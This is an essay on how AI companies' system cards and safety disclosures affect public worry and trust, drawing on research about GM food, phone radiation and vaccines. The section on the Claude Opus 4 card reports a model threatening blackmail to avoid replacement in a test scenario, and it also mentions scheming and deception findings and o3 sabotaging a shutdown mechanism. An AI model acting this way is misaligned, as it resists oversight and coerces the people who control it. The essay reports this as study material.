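Coppock's account, unlike Kahan's, implies that people who admire large companies and people who distrust them should both become slightly less worried when a system card reports a reassuring test result, and slightly more worried when it reports an alarming one. This prediction would change if readers treated the card mainly as a sign of which side to take.

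### Three lessons on genetically modified food

All of this concerns short messages, but McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues (2019), in *Modifying attitudes about modified foods*, tried teaching instead. They recruited 231 American students for an online study with five weekly sessions of about 20 minutes each. In the first and last sessions, the students answered questions about genetically modified food, including how risky they thought it was. In the middle three, half of them used free online videos and graphics to learn about genes, DNA and how scientists modify them, while the other half had similar lessons on nutrition.

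In their genetics lessons, McPhetres and colleagues never claimed that genetically modified food was safe, and they encouraged students to make up their own minds. They chose this approach because earlier campaigns that argued for safety had gone badly. One of these, by Scholderer and Frewer, put European shoppers off modified products.

By the fifth week, the students who had studied genetics saw modified food as less risky than the control group did (d = 0.35) and had more favourable attitudes towards it overall (d = 0.41). On the 100-person scale, a shift of 0.35 would put 64 people on the less worried side of the old midpoint, compared with 50 without the lessons. The students were still not experts, as their average score on a 14-question quiz about genetic modification rose from 4.8 to 6.3. The gains in attitude did not depend on how religious the students were or how much they preferred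 natural food, although the sample was too small to rule out modest differences.

The effect is about three times that of a consensus message on people's own beliefs, though the comparison is rough because the studies measured different things in different people. The teaching also took an hour, while a consensus message takes a few seconds to read. Most of the benefit may have come from the first 20 minutes. At the end of each session, the students said how willing they would be to eat a particular modified food, and the genetics group became more willing after the first lesson and then stayed at about that level. But the food changed each week, which makes the trend hard to interpret.

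The study has other weaknesses. McPhetres and colleagues did not preregister it, and they could analyse data from only 160 of the 231 students. They designed the lessons around the quiz, which covered the benefits and regulation of modified food as well as the science, so the teaching may have been less neutral than they intended. They also did not compare these lessons with ones that argued that modified food is safe, so nobody can tell whether the neutral tone made the difference.

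The students also took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that is supposed to show whether people link modified food with pleasant or unpleasant things, and their scores did not change. If the test works, the lessons lowered the students' considered judgment of the risk without changing their gut reaction. This bears on the affect heuristic, because it should not happen if people simply judge risk by their feelings. But psychologists disagree about how much such tests measure, so this is only a hint.

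Evidence from teaching about other hazards is limited. *Dynamics of Canadian perceptions of low-dose radiation following science-based educational communication sessions*, published in October 2026, reports that after sessions on low-dose radiation, most participants viewed it more favourably and a few viewed it less favourably. The study had no control group and no later follow-up.

The students in McPhetres's study earned course credit for attending, but hardly anyone outside the field will spend an hour on a system card. Most people who hear about one will get something closer to the single message, such as a headline or a sentence from a colleague.

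### What is left after a few weeks

Persuasion fades quickly. In Coppock's experiments, between a third and a half of the original effect remained after ten days. In the only experiment that ran to 30 days, the effect had not fallen any further.

Newer studies that followed people for longer have found less encouraging results. In *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a 2025 study with 2,588 participants, researchers sent people either one or three messages about climate change and questioned them for up to ten weeks. Three messages persuaded people no more than one did, but the effect was more durable at first. After a week, durability was 83% with three messages and 32% with one. After eight weeks, the advantage had disappeared, and only 6% to 8% of participants remained persuaded.

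Forgetting may be part of the problem. In *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, Chae, Groeling and Song (2026) followed 6,983 people in two preregistered experiments on fact-checks. In the second, they sent some participants simple "accuracy reminders" of the correction, and the correction's effect lasted significantly longer.

There are exceptions. The Republicans who read about election security still had more faith in elections two weeks later, after the vote. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, published in June 2026, reports the longest-lasting results, from social media advertisements about climate change aimed at people who do not read the news. In one comparison, people in the targeted group were 2.25 times more likely than others to hold accurate beliefs about the speed of climate change, and the difference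 remained 229 days after the campaign began. A second comparison showed a lasting effect on support for green energy, while a third showed none, possibly because of a badly worded question. These were quasi-experiments without full random assignment, so the groups may not be comparable. The researchers also counted the days from the campaign's launch, so some people may have seen the advertisements more recently.

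A company that publishes a system card every few months is therefore unlikely to have much cumulative effect on people who hear about each card only once. Journalists and critics who return to the same finding week after week may do more to keep it in people's minds.

### Three claims behind one slogan

Johnson (2022), in *Improving Measurement of Public Objective Knowledge About Hazards*, complains that both critics and defenders of the deficit model leave their position unclear. Someone who says that knowledge does not explain attitudes to a technology may mean that it has no effect on them, that its effect is small, or that it is not the main cause. Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for the others.

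Knowledge can change how people see risk. The consensus experiments and the genetics lessons both show this, and they assigned participants at random, so the people who received the information did not simply start out with different views. Johnson's review of survey research helps explain why knowledge can seem to have no effect. People who knew more about Ebola tended to see less risk in it, but people who knew more about the chemicals in second-hand e-cigarette vapour tended to see more. Knowledge about radioactive waste reduced support for nuclear power. In a study of soil polluted with heavy metals, knowledge and perceived risk were unrelated. A researcher who expected knowledge to make people calmer and averaged the results across hazards like these could find almost no effect, even if knowledge mattered in most cases.

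The claim that knowledge has a small effect fits single messages well. It also fits the link between knowledge of textbook science and attitudes to science in general, which the researchers who measured it called "shallow but broad". It fits knowledge of a particular technology less well. Johnson also suspects that poor quizzes make the relationship look weaker than it is. For example, some surveys have asked whether people know that nuclear power plants run on fission, which has no obvious bearing on how much they fear an accident.

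The evidence best supports the claim that knowledge is not the main cause. Before they taught anyone, McPhetres and colleagues surveyed 677 Americans and compared possible explanations for attitudes to genetically modified food. Knowledge of genetic modification had a partial correlation of 0.27 with favourable attitudes, meaning the correlation that remains after allowing for everything else in the survey. For a preference for natural food it was −0.57. Squaring these figures gives the share of the remaining variation that each one accounts for:

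0.27² ≈ 0.07, and 0.57² ≈ 0.32

Taste for natural food explains more than four times as much of the variation in attitudes to genetically modified food as knowledge does. This comparison somewhat overstates the influence of taste, because wanting food to be natural and disliking genetic modification are nearly the same attitude. Even so, knowledge can still have a real, modest effect when another cause is much stronger. Johnson adds that the stronger causes, such as ideology, may be much harder to change, and that a small effect can matter if it reaches enough people. If ten million people read a message with an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, nearly half a million more of them would end up above the previous median, at least for a while.

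Which facts people are given probably matters as much as how many. In *When Information Affects Attitudes*, researchers used AI language models to ask people about an issue they cared about and to identify the belief most central to their attitude. Some participants then read a factual argument against that belief, while others read one against a relevant belief they had not mentioned. Both arguments weakened the belief they addressed, and the effect persisted a week later. But arguments against the central belief changed people's attitudes more, and for longer. A leaflet about reactor deaths in an ordinary year doesn't address the central belief of someone who fears a rare disaster, and likewise a system card doesn't address that of someone who mainly fears losing a job.

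## The view that safety messages raise alarm

People who hold this view expect safety disclosures to raise alarm, just as a passenger who hears that the plane has six emergency exits may start to picture needing one. People also infer from a message about protection that someone sees a danger, and they tend to remember bad news longer than good news. A company that publishes a reassuring test result could therefore leave the public more worried than if it had published nothing.

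### What airlines stopped advertising

*What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026), a Fortune article from August, argues against Anthropic and its chief executive that safety messages raise alarm. The historian Richard Popp found that airlines had unwritten advertising rules by the 1930s. Their advertisements did not show mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because any of these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s, when it advertised its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 270 people. According to the aviation security expert Glen Winn, the whole industry gave up the word "safe" because of that disaster. Airlines still have to give safety briefings, but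 they have spent years turning them into short films and songs.

Gioino explains the taboo with the linguist George Lakoff's point that people told not to think of an elephant have to picture one first. Likewise, by constantly associating itself with safety, Anthropic implies that AI in general is unsafe. Engineers, corporate buyers and investors may take its talk of catastrophic risk as a sign of diligence, but Gioino suspects that everyone else remembers only the catastrophe. One Anthropic television advertisement opened on a burning house, then showed facial recognition and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked "Can AI be trusted?" Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at first thought it was satire.

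The airline history shows what advertisers believed about passengers, not how passengers reacted. Pan Am's campaign may have failed because a bombing undermined it, in which case the lesson is about promises a company cannot keep. The rules also date from a time when flying was far more dangerous. In the 1930s, an advertisement that kept people from thinking about crashes may have made them calmer but worse at judging the risk.

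Gioino also cites polls, including a Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up sharply from the year before. Opinion got worse while Anthropic was issuing warnings, but people were also using AI more, hearing about job losses and protesting against data centres. The polls cannot show how much each of these affected opinion.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei had answered a similar accusation ten days earlier in a post on X to the investor Gavin Baker. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He’s Not an AI Pessimist* quotes him as calling his messaging "about equally balanced between risks and benefits".

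In a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) copied onto his blog, Amodei wrote of the public's poor opinion of AI, "I think it is fundamentally a crisis of trust". He traced it back decades, to a general suspicion that companies, governments and the tech industry are always looking for new ways to exploit people. Gioino, summarizing the passage, wrote instead that Amodei blamed the industry's failure to deliver the benefits it had promised. Amodei did call undelivered benefits the most accurate criticism of AI companies, and he saw delivering them as the solution. He argued that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer", because most people would find an advertisement about curing it deceptive.

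Until then, Amodei intends to keep talking about the risks. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, quotes his view that, for public credibility, being honest is "no worse than, and may in fact be better than" ignoring risks that people already sense. This is a modest claim, since he is not saying that warnings make anyone calmer.

Amodei has an interest in the answer and, like Gioino, offers no measurement. Both explanations could also be true. People who distrust AI companies may believe their warnings but dismiss their reassurances. Distrust would then be the reason the warnings alarm them.

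The elephant argument works only if people do not already have the danger in mind, and by autumn 2026 that was hard to maintain. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a warning by Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, so the size of the audience seems to have depended more on the moment than on the argument. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the AI companies did not know how to promote the technology's benefits amid so many "horror stories". Views measure how often a post appeared on a screen, not whether people believed it. Still, few people who follow the news are likely to hear for the first time from a system card that AI might be dangerous.

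### Experiments on phone radiation

Researchers have tested the argument much more carefully with messages about mobile phones. Most health authorities see no convincing evidence that phone radiation below the legal limits is harmful, yet many publish precautionary information, which suggests protective measures such as using a headset. An experimenter can give all participants the same reassurance, mention a precaution to only some of them, and compare how worried the two groups are.

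*The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (Wiedemann and Schütz, 2005) reports two such experiments at the University of Innsbruck in Austria. In the first, 246 students and employees read that the risks of "electrosmog" were debated and that an international commission considered current exposure limits adequate. One group read only this, while each of the other groups also read about one precaution: the commission's advice to keep exposure as low as possible, local demands to keep phone masts away from places such as schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's decision to make its limits ten times stricter where people spend long periods. Everyone then rated how threatened they felt, from 1 to 7.

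All three precautions raised the average rating by a similar amount, although the result for the commission's advice fell just short of statistical significance. The groups had rated six other risks, such as nuclear power and crime, similarly before they read anything, so the precautions probably caused the increase. In the second experiment, with 84 people, Wiedemann and Schütz told some participants that many local authorities wanted residents to help decide where masts should go. This did not significantly change how threatened people felt, but it lowered their trust that public health was protected.

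These results fit the elephant argument less well than they first appear to. Every participant read about a debate over risks, so they were all already thinking about the danger. The extra worry must have come from what the precaution implied. It was reasonable for participants to infer danger from it, because a country that makes a limit ten times stricter may well have a reason. Wiedemann and Schütz also told half of the participants that some scientists doubted whether current protection was sufficient, and this made no difference. Participants seem to have paid more attention to the authorities' actions than to scientists' doubts.

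Later experiments mostly pointed the same way. Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann (2020), in *A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies*, found 14 studies of precautionary information and pooled the evidence. The information raised the perceived risk of phones by g = 0.16, with a plausible range from 0.05 to 0.26, and that of masts by g = 0.17. A shift of 0.16 moves about six people in 100 from below the old midpoint to above it. This effect seems small, and it is close to the 0.12 by which a message about scientific consensus changes people's own beliefs, though the two outcomes are not strictly comparable.

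The alarm also seems to have few consequences. In the dissertation *The Public's Reactions to Precaution*, Böhmert (2018) tested whether precautionary advice made people anxious or made them report more symptoms near what they believed was a working wireless antenna. The advice did neither, and Böhmert concluded that the rise in perceived risk was too small to have further effects.

### Two newer trials

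More recent research has found even less alarm. Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2025), in *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?*, tested 1,448 adults in Germany and Greece. Everyone read in a text from a fictional radiation protection agency that there was no evidence of harm below the legal limits but that some uncertainty remained. About half also read six tips for reducing their own exposure, such as keeping calls short.

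The researchers expected the tips to raise worry and lower trust, but neither changed significantly. The tips affected only one measure of perceived risk, and only in Germany. When asked how dangerous phone radiation is "if you do not take any precautions", Germans who had read the tips gave an average of 3.56 out of 7, compared with 3.21 for those who had not. People who read the tips also felt more able to control their exposure. The result for worry is slightly uncertain, because the tips did raise worry in Germany when the researchers adjusted for how much people already thought about the subject. With the same adjustment, the tips raised trust in Greece.

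In a second trial, reported in *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026) divided 2,169 people from the same two countries into three groups. One read the basic text, another read the text with tips, and the third also read an explanation of how precaution, which deals with a possible harm, differs from prevention, which deals with a known one. The team hoped the explanation would help people understand why an agency gives advice about a harm it has not found, since not knowing might make them suspicious.

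| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Basic text | Text with tips | Text with tips and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about phones and masts | 3.31 | 3.44 | 3.61 |
| Danger if you take no precautions | 3.90 | 4.26 | 4.34 |
| Danger if you take precautions | 3.05 | 3.14 | 3.27 |
| Trust in radiation authorities | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.37 |

The tips alone clearly raised only one rating, that of danger without precautions (d = 0.27). That may not be alarm in the ordinary sense, since advice to use a headset suggests that going without one is more dangerous. Adding the explanation did not calm readers. The longest text raised worry by d = 0.19 compared with the basic text, and trust did not change significantly in any group.

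People who read the explanation were not significantly more worried than those who read the tips alone, so the study does not show that the explanation itself caused harm. They spent the longest on the survey, about nine minutes compared with six and a half for the basic group. Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues suggest that a longer text may have made people think harder about the subject, or that people may have taken its length as a sign that the subject was serious. Nationality mattered far more than wording, with Greeks more worried than Germans by d = 1.19, about six times the effect of the longest text.

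### Why the newer trials found less

Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues think the main reason may be who has to act. Earlier researchers mostly described measures that institutions take, such as stricter limits, while the new tips covered steps people can take with their own phones. Someone in Innsbruck who reads about headsets can buy one, but if they read that Switzerland has tightened its limits, they can only wonder why Austria has not. The explanation fits research on dread, which lists lack of control among the qualities that make a hazard frightening, but the team knew of no experiment that had directly compared the two kinds of precaution.

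Other differences could matter as much. "Electrosmog" is an uglier word than "electromagnetic fields", and phone radiation may upset people less than it did twenty years ago. Advice that people can follow themselves is not always harmless either. Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016), in *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?*, studied 1,717 people and told some of them why the recommended precautions work. The explanation raised their rating of the danger of taking no precautions.

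The old and new findings also conflict less than they seem to. In the larger trial, the tips raised worry from 3.31 to 3.44, and the standard deviation was about 1.70:

d = (3.44 − 3.31) / 1.70 ≈ 0.08

With a little over 700 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.10 in either direction. The true effect could therefore be zero or the 0.16 that Boehmert and colleagues found for phones. The same team ran both trials in March and April 2024 with similar texts, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Practical advice most likely raises worry slightly or not at all.

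System cards contain almost no practical advice of this kind. Readers cannot install Anthropic's filters against biological weapons or check that they work. If the older radiation studies are a guide, news that a company has added such a safeguard should make people slightly more worried. This is an inference from phones to AI, but one system card shows how such news could raise worry.

### The Claude Opus 4 system card

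In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but could not rule it out, and the system card called the step "a precautionary, provisional action". In *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail*, Axios reported that Anthropic considered the model so powerful that it had put it at Level 3 of a four-point scale, meaning "significantly higher risk". Axios mentioned extra safety measures, but it treated a precaution against a possible danger as a sign of a real one, much as Wiedemann and Schütz would have predicted.

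The headline came from a different part of the card. In one set of tests, Anthropic gave the model a role in a fictional company, where it learned that it would soon be replaced and found compromising information about the engineer responsible. The model often threatened to reveal the information if the replacement went ahead, and it did so more often than earlier models had. Even when the new system supposedly shared its values, it made the threat in 84% of runs.

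Anthropic also explained in the card that it had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement, and had instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences for its goals. When the model had ethical options, such as sending pleas to decision-makers, it strongly preferred them. Anthropic described such extreme actions as blackmail as "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models, and did not think they reflected how the model behaves in ordinary use. It found many kinds of "concerning behavior" but no "major new risk".

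The 84% rate applies to one scenario that Anthropic built to provoke the behaviour, while "rare" describes the final model's behaviour more generally, so the two are compatible even though they look contradictory. Readers need both to judge the risk, but they are four pages apart in the card.

The headlines mentioned neither. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) quotes several in which the model "will scheme" or had "resorted to blackmail". The Axios article, unlike its headline, explained that the emails in the test were fictional and that the model had tried less drastic steps first. It also reported Anthropic's assurance that the released version was safe. It did not mention that the test left only two options or that such behaviour was rare, but it also left out the 84% figure, perhaps the most alarming number in the story, and wrote only that the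 model had attempted blackmail "on multiple occasions".

Some of the alarming coverage was accurate. Axios reported that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had advised against releasing an early version of the model because it schemed and deceived more than any other model Apollo had tested. Anthropic had included Apollo's findings in its card. A reader who became more worried after learning this may have been judging the risk more accurately.

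Headlines show what editors expected people to read, not what the public believes. Goldman heard people call the results "scary" and "crazy", and reports that some social media users thought the card would make people distrust both the model and Anthropic. But people who post about a system card are unusual. To find out how the coverage affected everyone else, researchers would have to show the headline to some people, the headline with its context to others and neither to a third group, then ask all of them how risky they think AI is and what they think happened. Researchers would need the second question to distinguish people who wrongly believe that Claude blackmailed a real engineer from people who know it was a test and may be worried for good reason.

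### Whether other companies would disclose less

Goldman also worried about how Anthropic's competitors would react. Before the launch, Michael Gerstenhaber, an Anthropic manager, had said that the company shared its safety standards to press other laboratories to improve theirs. If those laboratories saw that openness led to a week of headlines about blackmail, they might keep quiet instead.

Google and OpenAI had already shown signs of reluctance to disclose safety information. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its model card only weeks later, and one governance expert called the card "meager". In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. The Claude coverage cannot explain these decisions because it came later. Companies may also hold back for other reasons, such as the legal consequences of admitting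 to a danger.

Competitors also kept publishing bad news afterwards. In 2026, for example, OpenAI reported in its public summary that GPT-6 Astra had "Critical" hacking ability. That counts against the prediction that companies would generally disclose less, although outsiders cannot know what else OpenAI might have disclosed if it had expected a friendlier reaction.

Silence might not have kept alarming results out of the news either. In the same month as the Claude launch, OpenAI opened a website about its safety evaluations. Within days Palisade Research, an outside group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that, in its tests, OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down. An airline can leave mountains out of its advertisements, but an AI company that sells access to its models cannot easily stop outsiders from testing them and publishing the results.

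## The view that disclosure should serve scrutiny, not reassurance

Supporters of this view think a company should try to deserve trust and publish what outsiders need to check whether it does, then leave people to decide for themselves. They don't think it should aim to calm the public, even when alarming results reach the news. They would consider a system card successful even if it made readers more worried, as long as the worry was justified.

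### Deserving trust before seeking it

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who has worked on trust for decades, thinks people often confuse trusting someone with whether that person deserves trust. In the Holberg Prize interview *What ought we do?*, she says, "Trustworthiness is more important than trust." Trust is only a response, and people want to give it to the trustworthy and withhold it from others.

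David Spiegelhalter, a Cambridge statistician, made this argument to AI researchers in *Making Algorithms Trustworthy* (2018), saying that organisations should not be aiming to "increase trust". They control how they behave and what evidence they give of it, but the audience decides whether to trust them.

O'Neill considers evidence useful when it bears on competence, honesty and reliability in the matter at hand. Someone could reasonably trust Anthropic to report a test score correctly but doubt its judgment about whether to release the model. Asking people whether they trust AI companies in general would not reveal this difference.

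According to REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary written for Britain's assessment of university research, O'Neill also argues that excessive rules to enforce transparency and accountability can undermine trust. This can happen because experts who expect the public to misunderstand their real reasons may invent simpler ones. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen fears a worse effect, that experts who cannot or will not deceive will start to act only on reasons that outsiders can follow, and so stop using their expertise.

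AI companies could run into this problem. Anthropic based its verdict on biological weapons partly on the impressions of specialists, and Mowshowitz dismissed its ratings as "vibes". If such criticism pushed Anthropic to rely only on scores, its verdicts would be easier to defend but might be less accurate. Still, Anthropic earns money when it releases a model, so outsiders have more reason to demand to see how it reached its verdicts than if it were a disinterested expert.

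### Four tests of a system card

O'Neill sets four tests for useful openness. People should be able to get the information (accessible), understand it (intelligible), use it in a decision they face (usable), and check the basis for it (assessable).

Anyone can download Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, but a reader has to find the relevant passage in about 210 pages. Some of the company's argument about overall risk is in a separate risk report that the public cannot read in full.

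The disclosure is hard to understand. A patient reader can see that the model scored far above human experts on a virology test, but few people know enough to get from there to the verdict that the risk of catastrophe is "low, but still not negligible". The verdict is in plain English but still unclear, since one reader may take "low" to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million.

The card is more useful to some readers than to others. A firm that wants to let the model browse the web can use the results of tests that hid hostile instructions in web pages. The card offers nothing to an office worker who fears losing a job, and people outside the company can do little with its conclusion about weapons except decide what rules to support.

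The card probably does worst on the fourth test. An outsider would need the same questions, settings and model to check the virology score. But only vetted users can use Mythos, and Fable refuses more questions about biology. Anthropic also has good reason not to publish everything about its weapons tests.

Even harmless tests are hard to check. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected public results for 5,816 AI models and looked for details such as the wording of the prompt and how much randomness the tester allowed in the answers. Of the results, 96.5% lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the test. When a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, the outsiders filled in 16.6% of these details and the developers none. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported results. When several organisations had reported the same measurement,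 their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. These figures cover the whole field, so they do not establish how Anthropic's card compares, but they suggest that readers should be slow to rely on a score that nobody else has reproduced.

A card can pass all four tests for a specialist at METR and fail three of them for a nurse. Companies could write a shorter version for the nurse, but the specialist would still need the long one.

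### What candour costs and what it earns

Companies may accept all this and still fear that candour will drive customers away. The best-known test of that fear involved COVID-19 vaccines. In 2021 Michael Bang Petersen, a political scientist at Aarhus University in Denmark, and colleagues ran preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. The researchers described a hypothetical vaccine either openly or in vague, reassuring terms. An open message might say that the vaccine was less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine, while a vague one might say that it was "sufficiently effective" or that its side effects were "acceptable".

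Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* reports that openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but protected their trust in the health authorities. Vague messages also lowered acceptance, and they weakened that trust and fed conspiracy theories. Petersen calls the hesitancy caused by openness "reason-based" because people were reacting to real drawbacks, which the authorities could still discuss.

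How much candour reduces people's willingness to be vaccinated therefore depends on the alternative. A message that was open about a vaccine's drawbacks did badly compared with one about a vaccine that had none. But the authorities could only choose whether to describe the vaccine they had openly or vaguely. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, read Petersen's results as showing that openness about drawbacks reduced willingness barely more than vague reassurance did.

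Spiegelhalter and colleagues published five rules for communicating evidence: inform rather than persuade, give a balanced account without pretending that weak and strong evidence are equal, admit uncertainty, state how good the evidence is, and correct likely misunderstandings in advance. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) then tested the five rules together in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*. Some of the people who wrote the rules also ran the test, but they preregistered it.

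The first experiment, in April 2021, involved British adults who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. One group of 977 read a persuasive text, adapted from the National Health Service website, that called the vaccines "safe and effective". Another group of 982 read a balanced version, which presented vaccination as a choice and gave trial results, the frequency of side effects and what scientists did not yet know. In the second experiment, 1,034 adults read about plans for a new nuclear power station, either in a text based on government documents or in a balanced rewrite.

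| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Persuasive text | Balanced text | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine information is trustworthy | 5.28 | 5.39 | 0.08 |
| Its producers are trustworthy | 5.16 | 5.28 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear information is trustworthy | 4.70 | 4.92 | 0.17 |
| Its producers are trustworthy | 4.35 | 4.63 | 0.20 |

The vaccine differences could easily be due to chance, but the nuclear ones are probably real. In both experiments, the balanced text increased trust most among people who were sceptical to begin with. Most of the vaccine group already thought well of vaccines, which may explain why the average hardly changed. Only the most enthusiastic 14% found the persuasive vaccine text slightly more trustworthy than the balanced one.

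People who read the persuasive nuclear text trusted it less but supported the power station more. Kerr and colleagues did not include a group that read nothing, so they could not tell whether one text had raised support or the other had lowered it. Intentions to get vaccinated did not differ. A company may have to choose between trust and sales, at least for some products. The researchers left the source of each text unnamed, but readers of a system card know that the company is describing its own product.

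Being candid about uncertainty may help preserve trust if the news later gets worse. In November 2020, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults to imagine an official announcing a new vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). Half read that it was 60% effective. The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that there might be things nobody knew yet. Both groups initially trusted the official equally. Then everyone learned that the best new research put the figure nearer 40%. Trust fell in both groups, but ended lower among those who had read the confident version (d = 0.34). That group was also less willing to be vaccinated, although this difference (d = 0.20) could be due to chance.

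The confident official had also promised that the vaccine would let the government lift restrictions, so the broken promise may have caused some of the disappointment. Stedtnitz and colleagues avoided this problem in December 2020 by giving 2,165 British adults the same estimate of a vaccine's safety or effectiveness and adding a range of uncertainty for some of them. The range did not significantly reduce belief in the figures or willingness to be vaccinated. When later results were worse but still within the range, people who had seen the range lost less confidence in the vaccine.

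A system card is like that first announcement in that later research may well contradict it. Anthropic has already had to raise its verdict on misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". If the vaccine results carry over to AI, readers who had seen the earlier doubts would have taken this change better than those who had seen only the verdict.

Unclear or incomplete messages may also do damage beyond their subject. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a survey of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, about 91% blamed communication they could not understand, and about 61% felt that key information was missing, such as the vaccine's harms and uncertainties. These are the respondents' own explanations and may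 not be the real causes.

Petersen expects the trust that openness preserves to help in the next health crisis, but *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* casts doubt on whether that trust would help. Researchers showed unvaccinated Germans real statements by scientists that had turned out to be either mostly right or mostly wrong. In a pretest, this had changed trust in science considerably (d = 0.74), but the study found no effect on people's intentions to protect their health.

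Supporters of the scrutiny view can accept that result. They recommend candour because people are entitled to the facts, whether or not the company gains anything from it. That reason may not be enough for a finance director, who has to consider the company's financial interests.

### Whether low trust is a problem to fix

Angela Bearth and Michael Siegrist, who study consumer behaviour at ETH Zurich, think experts have replaced one deficit model with another. Experts now accept that the public does not simply lack facts, but they complain that it lacks trust. Bearth and Siegrist (2022) call this the "trust deficit model" in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*. The model assumes that someone knows how worried people ought to be, and that this person is the right one to trust. Neither assumption is obviously true when experts disagree or have a commercial interest.

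On this argument, some distrust is healthy because it makes people ask for evidence and look for other sources. Anthropic's heading for its survey result, "The trust deficit", fits the pattern that Bearth and Siegrist criticise. Someone who thinks companies should not make decisions about AI alone could consider 15% trust sensible.

Bearth and Siegrist also describe how the fear of losing trust can distort decisions. After an earthquake and tsunami led to the meltdown of three reactors at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, Germany sped up its withdrawal from nuclear power, even though Chancellor Angela Merkel had been a strong advocate of nuclear power. Bearth and Siegrist think German politicians changed course partly because they feared that voters would stop trusting them too, with elections approaching.

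The argument's weakness is that it leaves open how much distrust is enough. Distrusting everything is no better calibrated than trusting everything, and O'Neill rejects it too. She wants people to have specific reasons for suspicion in each case. A reader of a system card has good reason to doubt a company's favourable verdict on its own model, but less reason to doubt a result that embarrasses the company, because the company gains little by making it up.

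### Companies as stewards

Some critics think companies talk about safety to keep control over how others judge them. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each site for words such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability" and took the top 25 relevant results. They then labelled passages by what the companies discussed and how, looking for ways that language gives some people authority over others.

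De and colleagues concluded that the companies present themselves as "proactive stewards of AI" while limiting outside oversight. The documents spread responsibility for safety among companies, governments and users, but are much vaguer about who is accountable when a model harms someone. The companies welcome regulation but want to shape it. Anthropic, for example, asked for rules that were "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law.

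The companies' best reply is in the same documents, where De and colleagues also found support for public transparency requirements and independent assessment. A company that only wanted to avoid oversight would have little reason to request either. Arguing for narrow rules is also different from limiting oversight, since governments can refuse. In September 2025, after the researchers had finished collecting documents, Anthropic endorsed the California bill that made some safety disclosure compulsory.

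The sample contains 28 opinion pieces and 38 news-style updates, where any company would describe itself favourably, but only nine guidance or research documents. The findings therefore apply better to the web pages that summarise a model's safety than to the long technical cards, which contain much more that an outsider could use against the company. Researchers who look for power in language will also usually find some. Even so, the point about accountability is hard to dismiss, because a company can report a test result in full without accepting any obligation if the result is bad.

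### Readers who can act

Hardly anyone reads a large company's audited accounts, but the accounts protect even people who never open them, because analysts, lenders and tax inspectors do. Supporters of the scrutiny view expect system cards to work the same way. *Transparent to whom*, an article on holding algorithms to account, argues that publication achieves no accountability without a "critical audience". Somebody has to be able to understand the material, want to find fault with it and have some way to make the company respond.

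AI companies' safety disclosures do have a small audience that scrutinizes them, including the journalists who reported the Claude blackmail test and the bloggers and independent evaluators who look for gaps in each new system card. A company that knows these people will read the card may also act differently before publishing it, since a skipped test is embarrassing to explain.

Regulators have the most power to make a company respond. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, so it excludes capable models trained with less computing power. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model the law covers, a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.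 They may remove trade secrets and security details, but must generally describe what kind of material they removed and why. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Companies must separately report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

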